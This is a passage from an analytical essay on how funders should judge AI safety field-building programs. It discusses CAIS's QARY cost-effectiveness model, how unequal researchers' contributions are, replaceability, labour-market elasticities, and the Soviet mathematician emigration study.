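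| Step | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cost and number of students | 28 | 560 |
| Career prospects and jobs | 130 | 2,600 |
| Ability and relevance | 900 | 18,000 |
| Productivity, leaving AI and delay | 17 | 340 |

The program starts at 560 QARYs per million dollars instead of 58 because it spends much less per student. At 1.16 QARYs per student, 28 QARYs corresponds to about 24 students, or roughly $2,000 each, compared with $20,000 in the simple example. A budget that small can hardly include the time of the researchers who supervise the students.

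The next step replaces the flat 2 percent with estimates of how likely students are to pursue safety research seriously, enter a leading PhD program and find a research job, with and without the stipend. It also counts jobs other than research scientist, so the result depends heavily on the professor's weight of 10. The modellers value the average PhD graduate at 0.67 of a scientist, and a 5 percent chance of becoming a professor would alone contribute 0.5. For the stipends, this step has the same effect as raising each student's chance of becoming a scientist from 2 percent to about 9 percent.

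The increase from 2,600 to 18,000 comes almost entirely from relevance, since the modellers assume these students have roughly average ability. They expect the stipends to move students towards topics that CAIS rates well above adversarial robustness. Without this sevenfold increase, the final figure would be about 49 instead of 340.

The last step divides the result by about 53 because undergraduates do most of their research many years after the program, when some have left AI and discounting has removed most of the work's value. The final 340 is fairly close to the original 560 only because large adjustments in opposite directions happen to cancel.

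The modellers applied the same steps to three other student programs, and the four rank in the same order at every stage: stipends, a student group at a top university, a summer course called MLSS, and the Atlas Fellowship, which gave high school students a scholarship and a ten-day program. The first stage uses only the cost per participant, so a funder could have got the same ranking by dividing each budget by the number of students. The later assumptions do change the gaps between programs, with stipends going from 37 times as cost-effective as Atlas to about 72 times.

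### The results

*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research*, published on the same day, applies the method to events for people who already work in machine learning. Three took place at leading conferences: a social event, a workshop with awards for papers, and a prize competition on detecting trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model. The paper also evaluates two hypothetical programs, a cheaper workshop and a prize for work on making AI systems averse to power. For comparison, it estimates the value of paying a scientist for one year or a PhD student for five.

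| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS summer course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| PhD student, five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research scientist, one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan detection prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
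| Cheaper workshop (hypothetical) | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| Power aversion prize (hypothetical) | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Conference social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The social event has by far the highest figure, at more than 6,000 times that of Atlas. It cost about $15 per person, compared with $200 for the workshop, $300 for the prize and $500,000 for the scientist. At that cost, even a tiny effect on each guest produces a very large ratio.

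A donor with $1 million can't buy 29,000 QARYs this way, because that would take about 190 such events, and the people worth inviting would soon have attended several. The modellers say that socials scale much less well than workshops and prizes, and that someone with a large budget would probably want several kinds of program. Even for a single event, the estimate is sensitive to costs. Only about half of the $5,200 varies with the number of guests, so a moderate rise in labour costs could leave no money for guests.

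### Where the baselines come from

The figures for the directly funded scientist and PhD student matter most to a funder choosing between training and research grants. In both cases, the modellers assume that the grant moves someone from a topic rated zero to trojans research, which CAIS rates at 10, and that the person has ten times the ability of an average machine learning researcher. A year of the scientist's work is worth 10 × 10 = 100 QARYs before other adjustments. Some of the work happens late in the year, and the scientist is slightly below peak productivity, which reduces the total to 84. At a cost of $500,000, that is about 170 QARYs per $1 million.

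The modellers explained the PhD student's much lower figure with a rough calculation. They started from the same 100, then multiplied by 0.5 because students midway through a PhD are about half as productive as they will be at their peak, by 0.1 for the job, by 5 for the number of years and by about 0.5 for the discount. This gives 12.5, which more exact inputs reduce to 8.7. The student costs half as much as the scientist but produces about a tenth of the QARYs.

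The modellers assume no such advantage in ability for participants in the student programs, rating most of them between 0.9 and 1.1 and the PhD students in the student group at 1.5. This difference is reasonable, since a funder can read an established scientist's papers but can't know which undergraduates will be exceptional. But the comparison depends on whether the funder can find and hire someone ten times as able as the average. With a scientist of average ability, direct funding would produce 17 QARYs per $1 million, less than the summer course. With a scientist ten times as able who worked on a topic rated 100, as the modellers assume for the power aversion prize, it would produce about 1,700, five times as many as the stipends.

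The assumption that the scientist would otherwise do irrelevant work also favours direct funding. It may be right for a grant that persuades someone to change fields, but many research grants go to people who already work on alignment.

### Guesses as inputs

The modellers acknowledge that most of their inputs were "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought" and then adjusted for consistency and for differences of opinion between CAIS staff and people who run programs. The organisers of Atlas were too busy to discuss the numbers, so the modellers tried to lean towards optimism where they were very unsure. Atlas still came last, but the model does not count its aims beyond technical safety research.

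Robustness tests offer only limited reassurance. The modellers varied labour costs, fixed costs, job prospects and the gap between scientists and other jobs, and found the results for student programs surprisingly stable. Only one change moved any program's cost-effectiveness by a factor of about three or more. However, they varied job prospects by only about a third, a small change for a guess. They also describe these inputs as the less contentious ones, and say that two plausible views about relevance could lead to results a thousand times apart.

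Relevance also makes the results hard to use for a funder who disagrees with CAIS. A program that steers people towards topics CAIS favours will score well even if those topics turn out to be unimportant. If a funder's ratings all differed from CAIS's by the same factor, the comparison between programs would still hold. But a funder who thinks interpretability is worth ten times as much as trojans research, for example, would have to find out what each program's participants work on and rerun the model.

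### Tiny effects on many people

The figure for the social event drew the most detailed criticism. A reader who looked through the code worked out that the modellers expected the event to raise the average relevance of a guest's later research from 0.206 to 0.257, a 25 percent increase that the reader found surprising for a social event. The reader also noticed that one calculation used 400 guests and another about 312, though this discrepancy matters much less than the size of the effect.

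A funder would expect an increase as small as 0.05 if there were a 20 percent chance that just one of 400 guests moved from a topic rated zero to one rated 100. But the model applies the increase to everyone, and it counts about 310 people as 680 scientists because some of them are professors. The result is about 35 QARYs a year, or 150 over their careers after discounting, which makes one evening worth nearly twice as much as a year's work by the exceptional scientist in the baseline.

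If the chance were 2 percent instead of 20, the social would produce about 2,900 QARYs per $1 million and rank below the workshop. Almost no survey of guests could be used to distinguish between these two chances. The estimate for the prize depends on a similarly small change. The modellers expect the average relevance of later research by the scientists, professors and PhD students who enter to rise from 5.05 to 5.15.

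When someone asked where such numbers came from, the modellers said they had asked people with experience of each program what participants worked on before and after it, and had then applied CAIS's ratings. They called this method far from perfect, but argued that it had little influence on the ranking of the professional programs, because the assumed effects differ by a factor of only about two, while the cost per person differs by a factor of about 20 and the average weight for jobs by about seven. The questioner objected that the ranking would change if workshops actually redirected a hundred times as many careers as socials. I think this objection is right, because the similarity of the effects is one of the guesses.

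The modellers suggest it would be better to compare participants' research before and after a program with the research of similar people who didn't take part. This would work best for the stipends and the summer course, where the expected changes are larger. It could also show whether people keep working on their new topics, which matters because most of the benefit comes from later work.

### Work that counts for nothing

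A QARY measures only research, so the work of a lobbyist, a politician or a government official has no value in the model. This rules out any comparison with policy grants and distorts the comparison between training programs. A program gets credit if a fellow becomes a university researcher, but none if the same fellow drafts safety rules for a government.

The modellers acknowledge this problem and suggest two ways around it. A funder could estimate how QARYs affect a later outcome, such as the risk of catastrophe, and compare research with policy on that scale. Or it could set a fixed exchange rate, for instance by treating a year of policy work as worth five QARYs. A fixed rate would keep the funder's decisions consistent, but the choice between research and policy would then depend largely on that rate, which the model can't provide.

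The model also treats programs as independent, which the modellers acknowledge as a limitation. Stipends are worth more if there are enough supervisors, and a student group is worth more if its members can later get stipends. A funder that put all its money into the program with the highest figure would therefore soon get less from it than the model predicts.

### What became of the model

CAIS published the code so that others could check and extend it. One reader found that every ability setting in the parameter files was one, asked where the tenfold ability in the baselines came from, and got no answer in the discussion. The published figure of 84 is impossible without the tenfold ability, so the modellers must have applied it somewhere else. A funder who wants to change this assumption needs to know where it is applied.

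Nobody seems to have published an updated version. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) code repository, *AI safety cost-effectiveness*, shows only three sets of changes. CAIS said in 2023 that the models had helped it evaluate programs, but when a reader asked whether the results had changed its spending, nobody replied in the discussion. GiveWiki, which recommends charities, linked to the professional estimates in November 2023. The Centre for Effective Altruism linked to the student estimates in April 2024, while seeking a cofounder for an organisation to support AI safety groups. These links don't show that either organisation relied on the estimates.

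Holton, who had studied AI Safety Camp, a program for new researchers, made the clearest attempt to use the unit elsewhere. Holton assumed that each new researcher would cost $30,000 and produce ten QARYs, or 333 QARYs per $1 million. Someone pointed out in reply that ten years of work are worth much less than ten QARYs after discounting, and that the model gives an engineer only a tenth of the weight of a scientist. Holton then counted only the half of participants who seemed likely to become scientists, valued ten years of each one's work at 4.5 QARYs, and got about 75 QARYs per $1 million. Holton added that even this was too high, because new researchers take time to enter the field, and a three-year delay would halve the figure.

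## How unequal researchers' contributions are

Direct funding looks good in the QARY model because the model assumes that a funder can hire a scientist ten times as able as the average. If researchers differ that much, whom to fund can matter more than how many people to fund. Whether it does depends on how large the differences actually are, how much of them is luck, and whether anyone can predict them.

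### The arithmetic of a heavy tail

A distribution has a heavy tail when a few cases account for most of the total. The simplest example is the *Pareto distribution*, in which everyone produces at least some minimum amount m, and the share of people who produce more than x is (m/x)^α. The exponent α sets how quickly large values become rare. At α = 2, someone with ten times the output is 100 times as rare, but at α = 1 only ten times as rare. As long as α is above 1:

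- the mean is m × α/(α − 1)
- the median is m × 2^(1/α)
- the top fraction p of people produce a share p^(1 − 1/α) of the total

If impact follows a Pareto distribution and 10 percent of researchers produce 90 percent of it, then 0.1^(1 − 1/α) = 0.9, which gives an exponent α of about 1.05. The mean impact is then about 22 times the minimum and the median only 1.9 times, so the median researcher has roughly a tenth of the mean impact. Only (1/22)^1.05, or 4 percent, of researchers exceed the mean, so dividing the field's total impact by its head count would overstate the impact of nearly all of them.

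These results are sensitive to the starting assumption:

| Share produced by the top 10 percent | Exponent | Share produced by the top 1 percent | Median as a share of the mean | People below the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.43 | 25% | 49% | 82% |
| 80% | 1.11 | 64% | 18% | 92% |
| 90% | 1.05 | 81% | 9% | 96% |

In the 90 percent case, a small cohort's average is very weak evidence about a program. A fellowship that draws 20 people from this distribution has a 45 percent chance of getting nobody above the mean. Its fellows will typically average about a fifth of the true mean, and only about one cohort in 20 will reach it. A cohort of 100 will typically average about a quarter of the true mean. To halve the typical error in an average, a funder would have to observe nearly four million times as many people, compared with four times as many if outcomes were thin-tailed.

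Most programs would therefore look worse than they are, and a few would look much better than they are. Two fellowships with the same teaching and the same applicants could have very different records because one happened to admit an exceptional researcher.

### What the data on scientists show

Alfred Lotka counted papers per author in chemistry and physics in 1926 and found that the number of authors with n papers falls roughly as 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two and one with ten. If the law held exactly, 61 percent of authors would publish only once and 6 percent would publish ten papers or more. The distribution's tail is slightly heavier than in the 90 percent case, with a Pareto exponent of 1. Lotka's counts measure how much people publish, not the quality of their work.

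Other measures are less extreme. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) reviewed research from several fields and found that the top 10 percent account for between a third and almost all of the total in heavy-tailed measures such as citations, income and startup profits. In many ordinary jobs, they account for about a quarter of output. According to the review, a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve, usually fits the data at least as well as a Pareto distribution. This matters to a funder because averages from a log-normal distribution become stable with much less data.

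*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known attempt to separate ability from luck. It followed 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between.

This could mean that success is a lottery in which productive scientists simply hold more tickets. Sinatra and colleagues tested that model and rejected it, because the physicists with the biggest hits also had better papers the rest of the time. Their alternative was:

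citations of a paper = Q × p

Here p is the potential of the project, which everyone draws from the same distribution, and Q is a constant for each scientist that raises or lowers the result. On a logarithmic scale, p has a variance of 0.93 and Q only 0.21, so luck accounts for about four fifths of the variation between papers. The number of papers a scientist writes has a variance of 0.33 and a weak positive relationship with Q. If all three are log-normal, as the model assumes, these figures imply the following:

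| | Share of the top 10 percent | Share of the top 1 percent | Median as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability (Q) | 21% | 3% | 90% |
| Expected career total (Q × number of papers) | 33% | 7% | 70% |
| A single paper | 42% | 10% | 57% |

None of these comes close to 10 percent of people producing 90 percent of the impact. Ability by itself is spread about as evenly as output is in the ordinary jobs that 80,000 Hours reviewed. Only about one physicist in 1,200 would have an expected career total ten times the average, so the QARY model's tenfold scientist appears to be rare. However, everyone in this sample had already come through two decades of academic selection. The spread must be wider among all those who start a research career, which is the group a training program chooses from.

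### Heavy-tailed results without heavy-tailed ability

Chance can make citation counts very unequal even between similar papers, because scientists tend to cite what others have already cited. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that a model of such copying could also explain the pattern that Sinatra and colleagues attribute to Q. It cites earlier work on misprints spreading from one reference list to the next, which suggested that scientists copy about 80 percent of their citations from other papers.

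Even if Q is real, it need not be talent. Sinatra and colleagues say it may partly reflect a scientist's education, institution or subfield, and they found no simple explanation for it. Q was at least stable for most of the 823 physicists with 50 or more papers. For 95 percent of them, it changed no more between the first and second halves of their careers than chance would produce. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) argues that a constant Q is not enough because it doesn't capture how impact changes within a career.

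Citations to a scientist's own papers also leave out the effect on other people's work. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) examines 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. It compares their coauthors, about 47 for each, with similar scientists whose eminent coauthors had not died. After an eminent scientist died, the coauthors' quality-adjusted publications fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. Across 47 coauthors, that loss equals the output of two to four average coauthors, in addition to the loss of the eminent scientist's own work.

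The loss was larger for coauthors who worked on topics similar to the star's. It was no larger for those whose star had good connections at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. This suggests that losing the star's ideas hurt coauthors more than losing the star's influence over grants.

But a star can also keep other people out of a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that after an eminent scientist died, collaborators published less in the scientist's field and outsiders published markedly more. *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015), a summary of an earlier version, reported that outsiders' articles rose by 8 percent on average and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. So a star's net contribution is smaller than their own papers plus the help they give coauthors.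 In a field as small as alignment, a few prominent researchers could have a similar effect on which ideas newcomers pursue.

### Can anyone predict the tail?

Differences between researchers' contributions help a funder choose whom to support only if the funder can tell beforehand who is likely to contribute more. 80,000 Hours concludes that future output is probably heavy-tailed in some fields, though less so than past results suggest. The clearest evidence it found comes from science, where International Mathematical Olympiad scores predict later publications.

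In the model of Sinatra and colleagues, a record of 20 papers is enough to estimate a researcher's Q to within about 10 percent. An established researcher applying for a grant may have such a record, but a fellowship applicant almost never does. This gives research grants an advantage that doesn't depend on how good the average recipient is.

Experts who read grant proposals can add some information about later results beyond what applicants' backgrounds show. The NIH asks panels of scientists to score applications and converts the scores to percentiles, where lower is better. Li and Agha compared these percentiles with the later results of 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Among applicants with similar backgrounds, a percentile about ten points worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations and 7 percent fewer publications. Reviewers were best at telling apart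 the strongest proposals. Grants with percentiles near zero produced about twice as many papers in the top 0.1 percent by citations as those near the tenth percentile.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, the range in which most funding decisions now fall. When they compared a random grant from the more cited half with one from the less cited half, the more cited grant had the better score 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The scores explained about 1 percent of the variation in productivity, and 17 percent of the grants with a perfect score led to no citations.

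The two results are compatible. In the reanalysis, each percentile point still corresponded to a difference of 9.6 citations, so a ten-point difference corresponded to 96 citations, compared with a median of about 128 per grant. Individual grants vary so much that even this difference explains almost none of the variation. Reviewers can therefore raise the average of a large portfolio even though their scores barely help predict how a single grant will do. Fang and colleagues note that part of the difference may be spurious, because papers have gained more citations over time and recent grants tend to have better scores.

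Neither analysis covers rejected proposals. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes a comparison between NIH grants above the normal funding threshold and a batch below it that was funded anyway. The higher-rated grants did better, but not by much.

For AI safety, the most detailed evidence comes from MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of five cohorts of applicants to the fellowship. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers. A combined score for research, technical and social skills worked well as a minimum bar, since mentors chose almost none of the lowest-scoring applicants in the final round. This shows that the score agreed with mentors' choices, but not that it predicts good research.

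Predictions of performance were weaker. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, information from applications explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. Each cohort had fewer than 70 fellows with complete data, so some of that fit is probably due to chance. The ratings may also be a poor measure of performance. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* finds that the ratings were only weakly related to reviewers' scores for the same fellows' research plans, and that the plan scores were almost unrelated to later publications.

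MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that applicants with high scores on a standard coding test were clearly more likely to get in, but among those admitted, scores correlated with mentors' ratings at only −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. It recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight. The data don't justify that, because mentors rated only the people MATS admitted. If weak coders get in only by being excellent at something else, coding scores will appear unrelated to performance among those admitted, even if they predict it well among all applicants. MATS could test this by admitting a few promising applicants regardless of their coding scores.

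### What this means for a funder

Suppose a fellowship has 1,000 applicants and room for 100, and a donor offers to pay for another 100. The value of the extra places depends on how unequal the applicants are and how well the program can rank them. The figures below are shares of what all 1,000 applicants would produce, and the middle rows use the spread in expected career totals among the physicists.

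| Inequality and quality of ranking | First 100 | Next 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Any distribution, no predictive power | 10% | 10% |
| Physicists' spread, a quarter of the variation predicted | 20% | 14% |
| Physicists' spread, perfect prediction | 33% | 17% |
| Top 10 percent produce 90 percent, perfect prediction | 90% | 3% |

In the last row, a donor who assumed the new fellows would match the existing ones would overestimate the expansion's output about thirtyfold. In the second row, the new fellows would produce about 73 percent as much as the first group, so funding them could still be a good use of money. Something like the second row seems most realistic for a fellowship, although the wider spread among beginners would make the marginal entrant look worse, and weaker prediction would make the two groups more alike.

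Better selection can also substitute for more places. If selection predicts a quarter of the variation rather than none, the first 100 fellows produce twice as much, the same as a random intake of 200. Interviews and work trials cost far less than 100 additional fellowships. But if selection explained only 1 percent of the variation, it would raise the cohort's output by about 16 percent, and some of the top-ranked people would be there by luck, which is one form of the optimizer's curse.

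When funders can't predict well who will contribute most, they may do better to admit many people cheaply and decide later whom to support. If one applicant in 100 is exceptional and nobody can tell which, a fellowship with 20 places has an 18 percent chance of including at least one exceptional person, while a short course with 200 places has an 87 percent chance. Admitting more people helps only if the course reveals who is exceptional, or is enough to start them on a career they would otherwise have missed. This approach suits courses better than mentored fellowships, because a mentor can supervise only a few people at once.

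Fang and colleagues similarly suggest that NIH reviewers identify the best 20 percent of proposals and then choose among them by lottery or according to the agency's priorities. A lottery that allowed a fair test of a fellowship would also save a safety funder scarce staff time.

### Reasons to doubt the picture

Almost all this evidence relies on citations, which are a weak proxy for safety value. A company can adopt a safeguard without publishing anything, and a widely cited paper on making models more capable might increase risk. We can't tell from the physicists' data whether contributions to safety are more or less unequal than citations. They could be less unequal if popularity exaggerates small differences in quality, or more unequal if most research has no effect on risk and a few results have a very large one.

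Counting papers also misses people who build organisations. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that 446 fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations, and that around 10 percent of alumni had co-founded AI safety startups. Apollo Research and Timaeus, both on its list, went on to employ other researchers, whose work would not appear in a count of the founders' own papers. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the field's culture rewards "lone genius" contributions over coordinating people. Selecting people mainly by their publication records would also undervalue founders.

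The value of a researcher's work also depends on the rest of the team. 80,000 Hours describes "o-ring" production, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, in which every step has to go right. If a project has ten steps and each succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole project succeeds 35 percent of the time, but raising each step to 95 percent raises the project's success rate to 60 percent. A team with one brilliant member and one careless one may therefore do worse than a team of competent people. For such work, a funder might get more from a good research manager or engineer than from another potential star researcher.

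Finally, the number of exceptional contributions depends on what researchers attempt. Braun, an interpretability researcher, argues that jobs and funding favour incremental safety research over ambitious work that may come to nothing. Ambitious proposals often lack short-term milestones, and the applicants may have no conventional record, so careful grantmakers have little to judge them by. A funder who selects for predictable output could end up with a higher median contribution but fewer breakthroughs. Braun doesn't know whether grantmakers could easily fix this, but says leading interpretability researchers could advise on many more proposals than funders currently send them.

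## What would have happened anyway

Even an excellent researcher adds little to a field if someone almost as good would have done the same job. The earlier comparison of two $1 million grants adjusted for this with invented factors of 0.5 and 0.4. Better estimates would depend mostly on whether the field is short of people or short of jobs.

### The replaceability argument

80,000 Hours based some of its early career advice on what it called replaceability. Its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Taking the job probably saves fewer than 100 extra lives, because someone else would otherwise have taken it and saved many of the same patients. In *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* (2014), MacAskill used the idea as one of four reasons to consider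 a lucrative career and give the earnings away.

To conclude that a newly hired alignment researcher adds almost nothing, a funder needs three premises:

1. The employer would otherwise have filled the post with someone else.
2. That person would have been almost as good.
3. That person, having lost the post, does nothing else of much use.

Often, no one else would have filled the post. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) mentions GiveWell, which had such specific requirements that it struggled to find staff. An employer like this hires anyone above its standard and otherwise leaves the post empty, so one more suitable candidate means nearly one more filled post. British medical schools, by contrast, have a more or less fixed number of places, so one more applicant adds no doctors. A funder can find out which case its grantees are closer to by asking what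 they did the last time their preferred candidate turned them down.

The second premise depends on how unequal the applicants are. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulated applicant pools of different sizes. If ability follows a bell curve, the gap between the best applicant and the runner-up shrinks to about 0.3 standard deviations as the pool grows. If ability is log-normal, the gap stays constant when the logarithm of ability has a standard deviation of 0.4. With a wider spread, the gap grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain someone exceptional.

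For the physicists Sinatra and colleagues studied, the figure is about 0.46. With that spread and 100 applicants, the best would typically be about 18 percent better than the runner-up, while the tenth would be only about 3 percent better than the eleventh. A lab with one post therefore loses more when its first choice declines than a fellowship with ten places does when a fellow drops out. But employers can't observe ability directly, and if their assessments explain a quarter of the variation in ability, the expected gap between their first and second choices shrinks to about 9 percent.

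Employers seem to think the gap between their first and second choices for a job is larger. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* questioned 25 people at a meeting of effective-altruist organisations. Their median estimate of the first choice's extra value was $50,000 for a junior hire and $225,000 for a senior one. These figures are probably too high, because employers know what the person they hired went on to do but have to imagine what the runner-up would have done. A different set of interview questions might also have reversed the order.

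80,000 Hours had said as early as 2012 that the importance of replaceability was uncertain, but it sometimes presented a simpler view in which a person's direct impact is usually close to zero. In 2015 it apologised because this view may have discouraged people from taking jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself. It also pointed out that if a job has a large impact, a person who takes it still has a large impact even if replaceability cuts that impact in half.

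### Following the vacancies

The third premise fails whenever the runner-up finds other useful work. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) called the comparison between a person and their immediate replacement the "Simple Analysis" and argued that it misses a chain of replacements. Suppose a new researcher, Ana, takes a senior post that would have gone to Ben. Ben takes a post that would have gone to Carla, and Carla starts a small project that nobody else would have run. The numbers are invented units of useful work per year.

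| Post | With Ana | Without Ana | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior post at a lab | Ana, 10 | Ben, 9 | 1 |
| Post at a nonprofit | Ben, 7 | Carla, 6 | 1 |
| Small project | Carla, 4 | Nobody, 0 | 4 |
| Total | 21 | 15 | 6 |

Ana appears to contribute 10 units, or only 1 when compared with Ben, but the field gains 6. Most of that gain comes from Carla's project, which Ana may never hear about. If Dan would otherwise have run that project and produced 3 units, the gain falls to 3, adjusted for whatever Dan does instead. A funder should also subtract what Ana would have done without the job. If she would have taken another safety post, her absence from that post starts a second chain of replacements, which the funder would also need to trace.

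Chains like this can break when a strong runner-up leaves the field even though another group would have wanted them. *More sharing of top candidates*, a memo for the 2025 meeting of the same forum, recommends that organisations tell each other about finalists they didn't hire, and calls this practice underused. Sharing names costs almost nothing, so it could be a cheaper way to gain researchers than training more of them.

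The people in the chain may also have different priorities. *Replaceability with differing priorities* argues that someone who takes a post from an equally suitable candidate may mostly be contributing to that candidate's priorities. If Ben cares more about animal welfare than AI and goes to work on it, a donor who only values AI safety should count his new job as zero. *Avoid the candidate bystander effect* raises the worse possibility that the runner-up falls back on a job making AI more capable. Applicants can hardly ever know what their rivals would do if rejected, but a fellowship could check back after a year and ask the people it rejected what they did instead.

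### One more person or one more post

Nobody can trace the chain for every researcher, but we can use supply and demand to estimate how many additional posts get filled on average, which is the question that matters most in Ana's case.

Let *s* be the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of people willing to work in a field rises when pay rises by 1 percent. Let *d* be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the number of posts falls when pay rises by 1 percent. Suppose the field has 1,000 people in 1,000 posts, with *s* = 0.5 and *d* = 1.5, and a program trains one more person. There are now 1,001 people for 1,000 posts, so pay falls by 0.05 percent, which is enough to make the numbers match. Employers create 0.75 of a post and 0.25 of a person leaves, so employment rises by 0.75.

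If a donor funds one more post instead, there are 1,001 posts for 1,000 people and pay rises by 0.05 percent. This attracts 0.25 of a person and leads other employers to give up 0.75 of a post, so employment rises by only 0.25. In general:

- one more trained person raises employment by d/(s + d)
- one more funded post raises employment by s/(s + d)

The two always add up to one, so whatever makes training more effective makes grants less effective.

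| Conditions | s | d | Gain from one trained person | Gain from one funded post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of people | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Employers respond more than workers | 0.5 | 1.5 | 75% | 25% |
| Both respond equally | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Workers respond more than employers | 2 | 0.5 | 20% | 80% |
| Fixed number of posts | 1 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

Training works best when employers have money but can't find people, while grants work best when many capable people would join if someone paid them. If 75 percent of trained people and 25 percent of funded posts add a researcher the field would otherwise have lacked, a donor should prefer funding a post only if it costs less than a third as much as adding a trained person for the same length of time.

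80,000 Hours argues that 1,000 extra workers would clearly have an effect, so one extra worker has a thousandth of that effect on average. Employers usually don't react to a 0.05 percent change in pay, but occasionally the extra worker is the one who makes an employer decide to expand.

A more serious problem is that safety nonprofits don't cut salaries whenever more people apply. If pay stays fixed and qualified applicants are queuing for posts, one more applicant doesn't increase the number of researchers employed, but one more funded post increases it by one. When posts are empty for lack of suitable people, it takes another suitable applicant, not another funded post, to increase that number. A field can have a queue of juniors and a shortage of research leads at the same time, in which case a donor gets little from training more juniors or from funding another post for a research lead.

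### What more money did to science

In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, Romer (2001) explained why research grants can fail to produce more research. Spending on researchers equals their number times their average pay, so if the number is fixed, 10 percent more spending just raises pay by 10 percent. He argued that the American government had made this mistake for twenty years by subsidising companies' research without checking whether universities would produce more scientists.

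The main evidence comes from *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998), which compared government research spending with scientists' wages. Federal research spending as a share of national income rose by 11 percent during the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984. Goolsbee estimated that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 percent. Higher pay also made research more expensive for firms without government funding, which crowded out some of their work. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high.

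Romer preferred to subsidise supply, through training grants to universities and better fellowships for graduate students. Supply responded so slowly partly because students knew little about what they would earn. Romer's assistant asked 60 leading graduate programs in science and engineering for information, and none sent the salaries of its graduates, while seven of ten business schools included them in the application packet. Foreign students responded more. Between 1986 and 1995, American universities doubled the number of science and engineering doctorates they gave to noncitizens, from 4,500 to 9,000, while the number they gave to citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000.

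Later research was more favourable to grants. In a 2020 study described by the technology think tank ITIF (2021), the economists Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen used changes in defence spending to estimate the effect of public research money in rich countries over 23 years. According to an abstract reproduced in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, a 10 percent increase in public funding for an industry's research led to 4.3 percent more private funding. Research employment also rose, so the extra money didn't all go into higher pay.

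Both findings may be right. Goolsbee's wage effects are clearest in the short run, before new students can graduate. An industry can also recruit scientists from other industries even if the country has no more of them overall. A safety funder can do the same, because it only needs more of the existing machine learning researchers to work on safety, and many could change topics within months. The supply of alignment researchers is therefore probably much more elastic than the supply of scientists as a whole, which makes grants look better than Romer's argument suggests. This applies less to people who can lead alignment research, since that takes experience.

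### When Soviet mathematicians arrived

Goolsbee and Romer studied the effects of more money, while Borjas and Doran studied the effects of more people in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, 336 of them to the United States. They averaged 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with 6.8 for the 29,392 Americans already active.

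The Soviet Union kept its mathematicians isolated for decades, so they specialised in different fields from Americans. They were strong in differential equations, for example, and did little statistics. Borjas and Doran could therefore compare Americans whose earlier work overlapped with Soviet fields to those whose work didn't, before and after 1992. On their main measure, an American whose fields matched the Soviet pattern perfectly published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose fields were unrelated to it. Over 17 years that is 2.2 papers, or about a third of the average American's output. The affected Americans also became less likely to write a highly cited paper and more likely to move to a weaker university or stop publishing.

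The newcomers brought useful ideas. American papers cited Soviet research about three times as often as before, and the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis got help with a problem that had stumped him for twenty years. But universities had a limited number of posts, journals had limited space, and readers had limited time. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the drop in the Americans' output, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they greatly increased the total.

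The 336 émigrés published about 9,100 papers, and a loss of only 0.3 papers per American would cancel that gain. A donor who had paid for the émigrés' move and counted their papers would have reported a great success. The donor could have missed the losses because they were spread over thousands of people.

Alignment's budget has grown quickly, unlike that of mathematics, so newcomers don't have to take existing researchers' jobs. They may still compete for mentors, computing power and the attention of the few people at AI companies who decide which safeguards to adopt. If a company can seriously consider only ten proposals a year, it can consider an eleventh good one only by dropping another.

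### Displacement in alignment research

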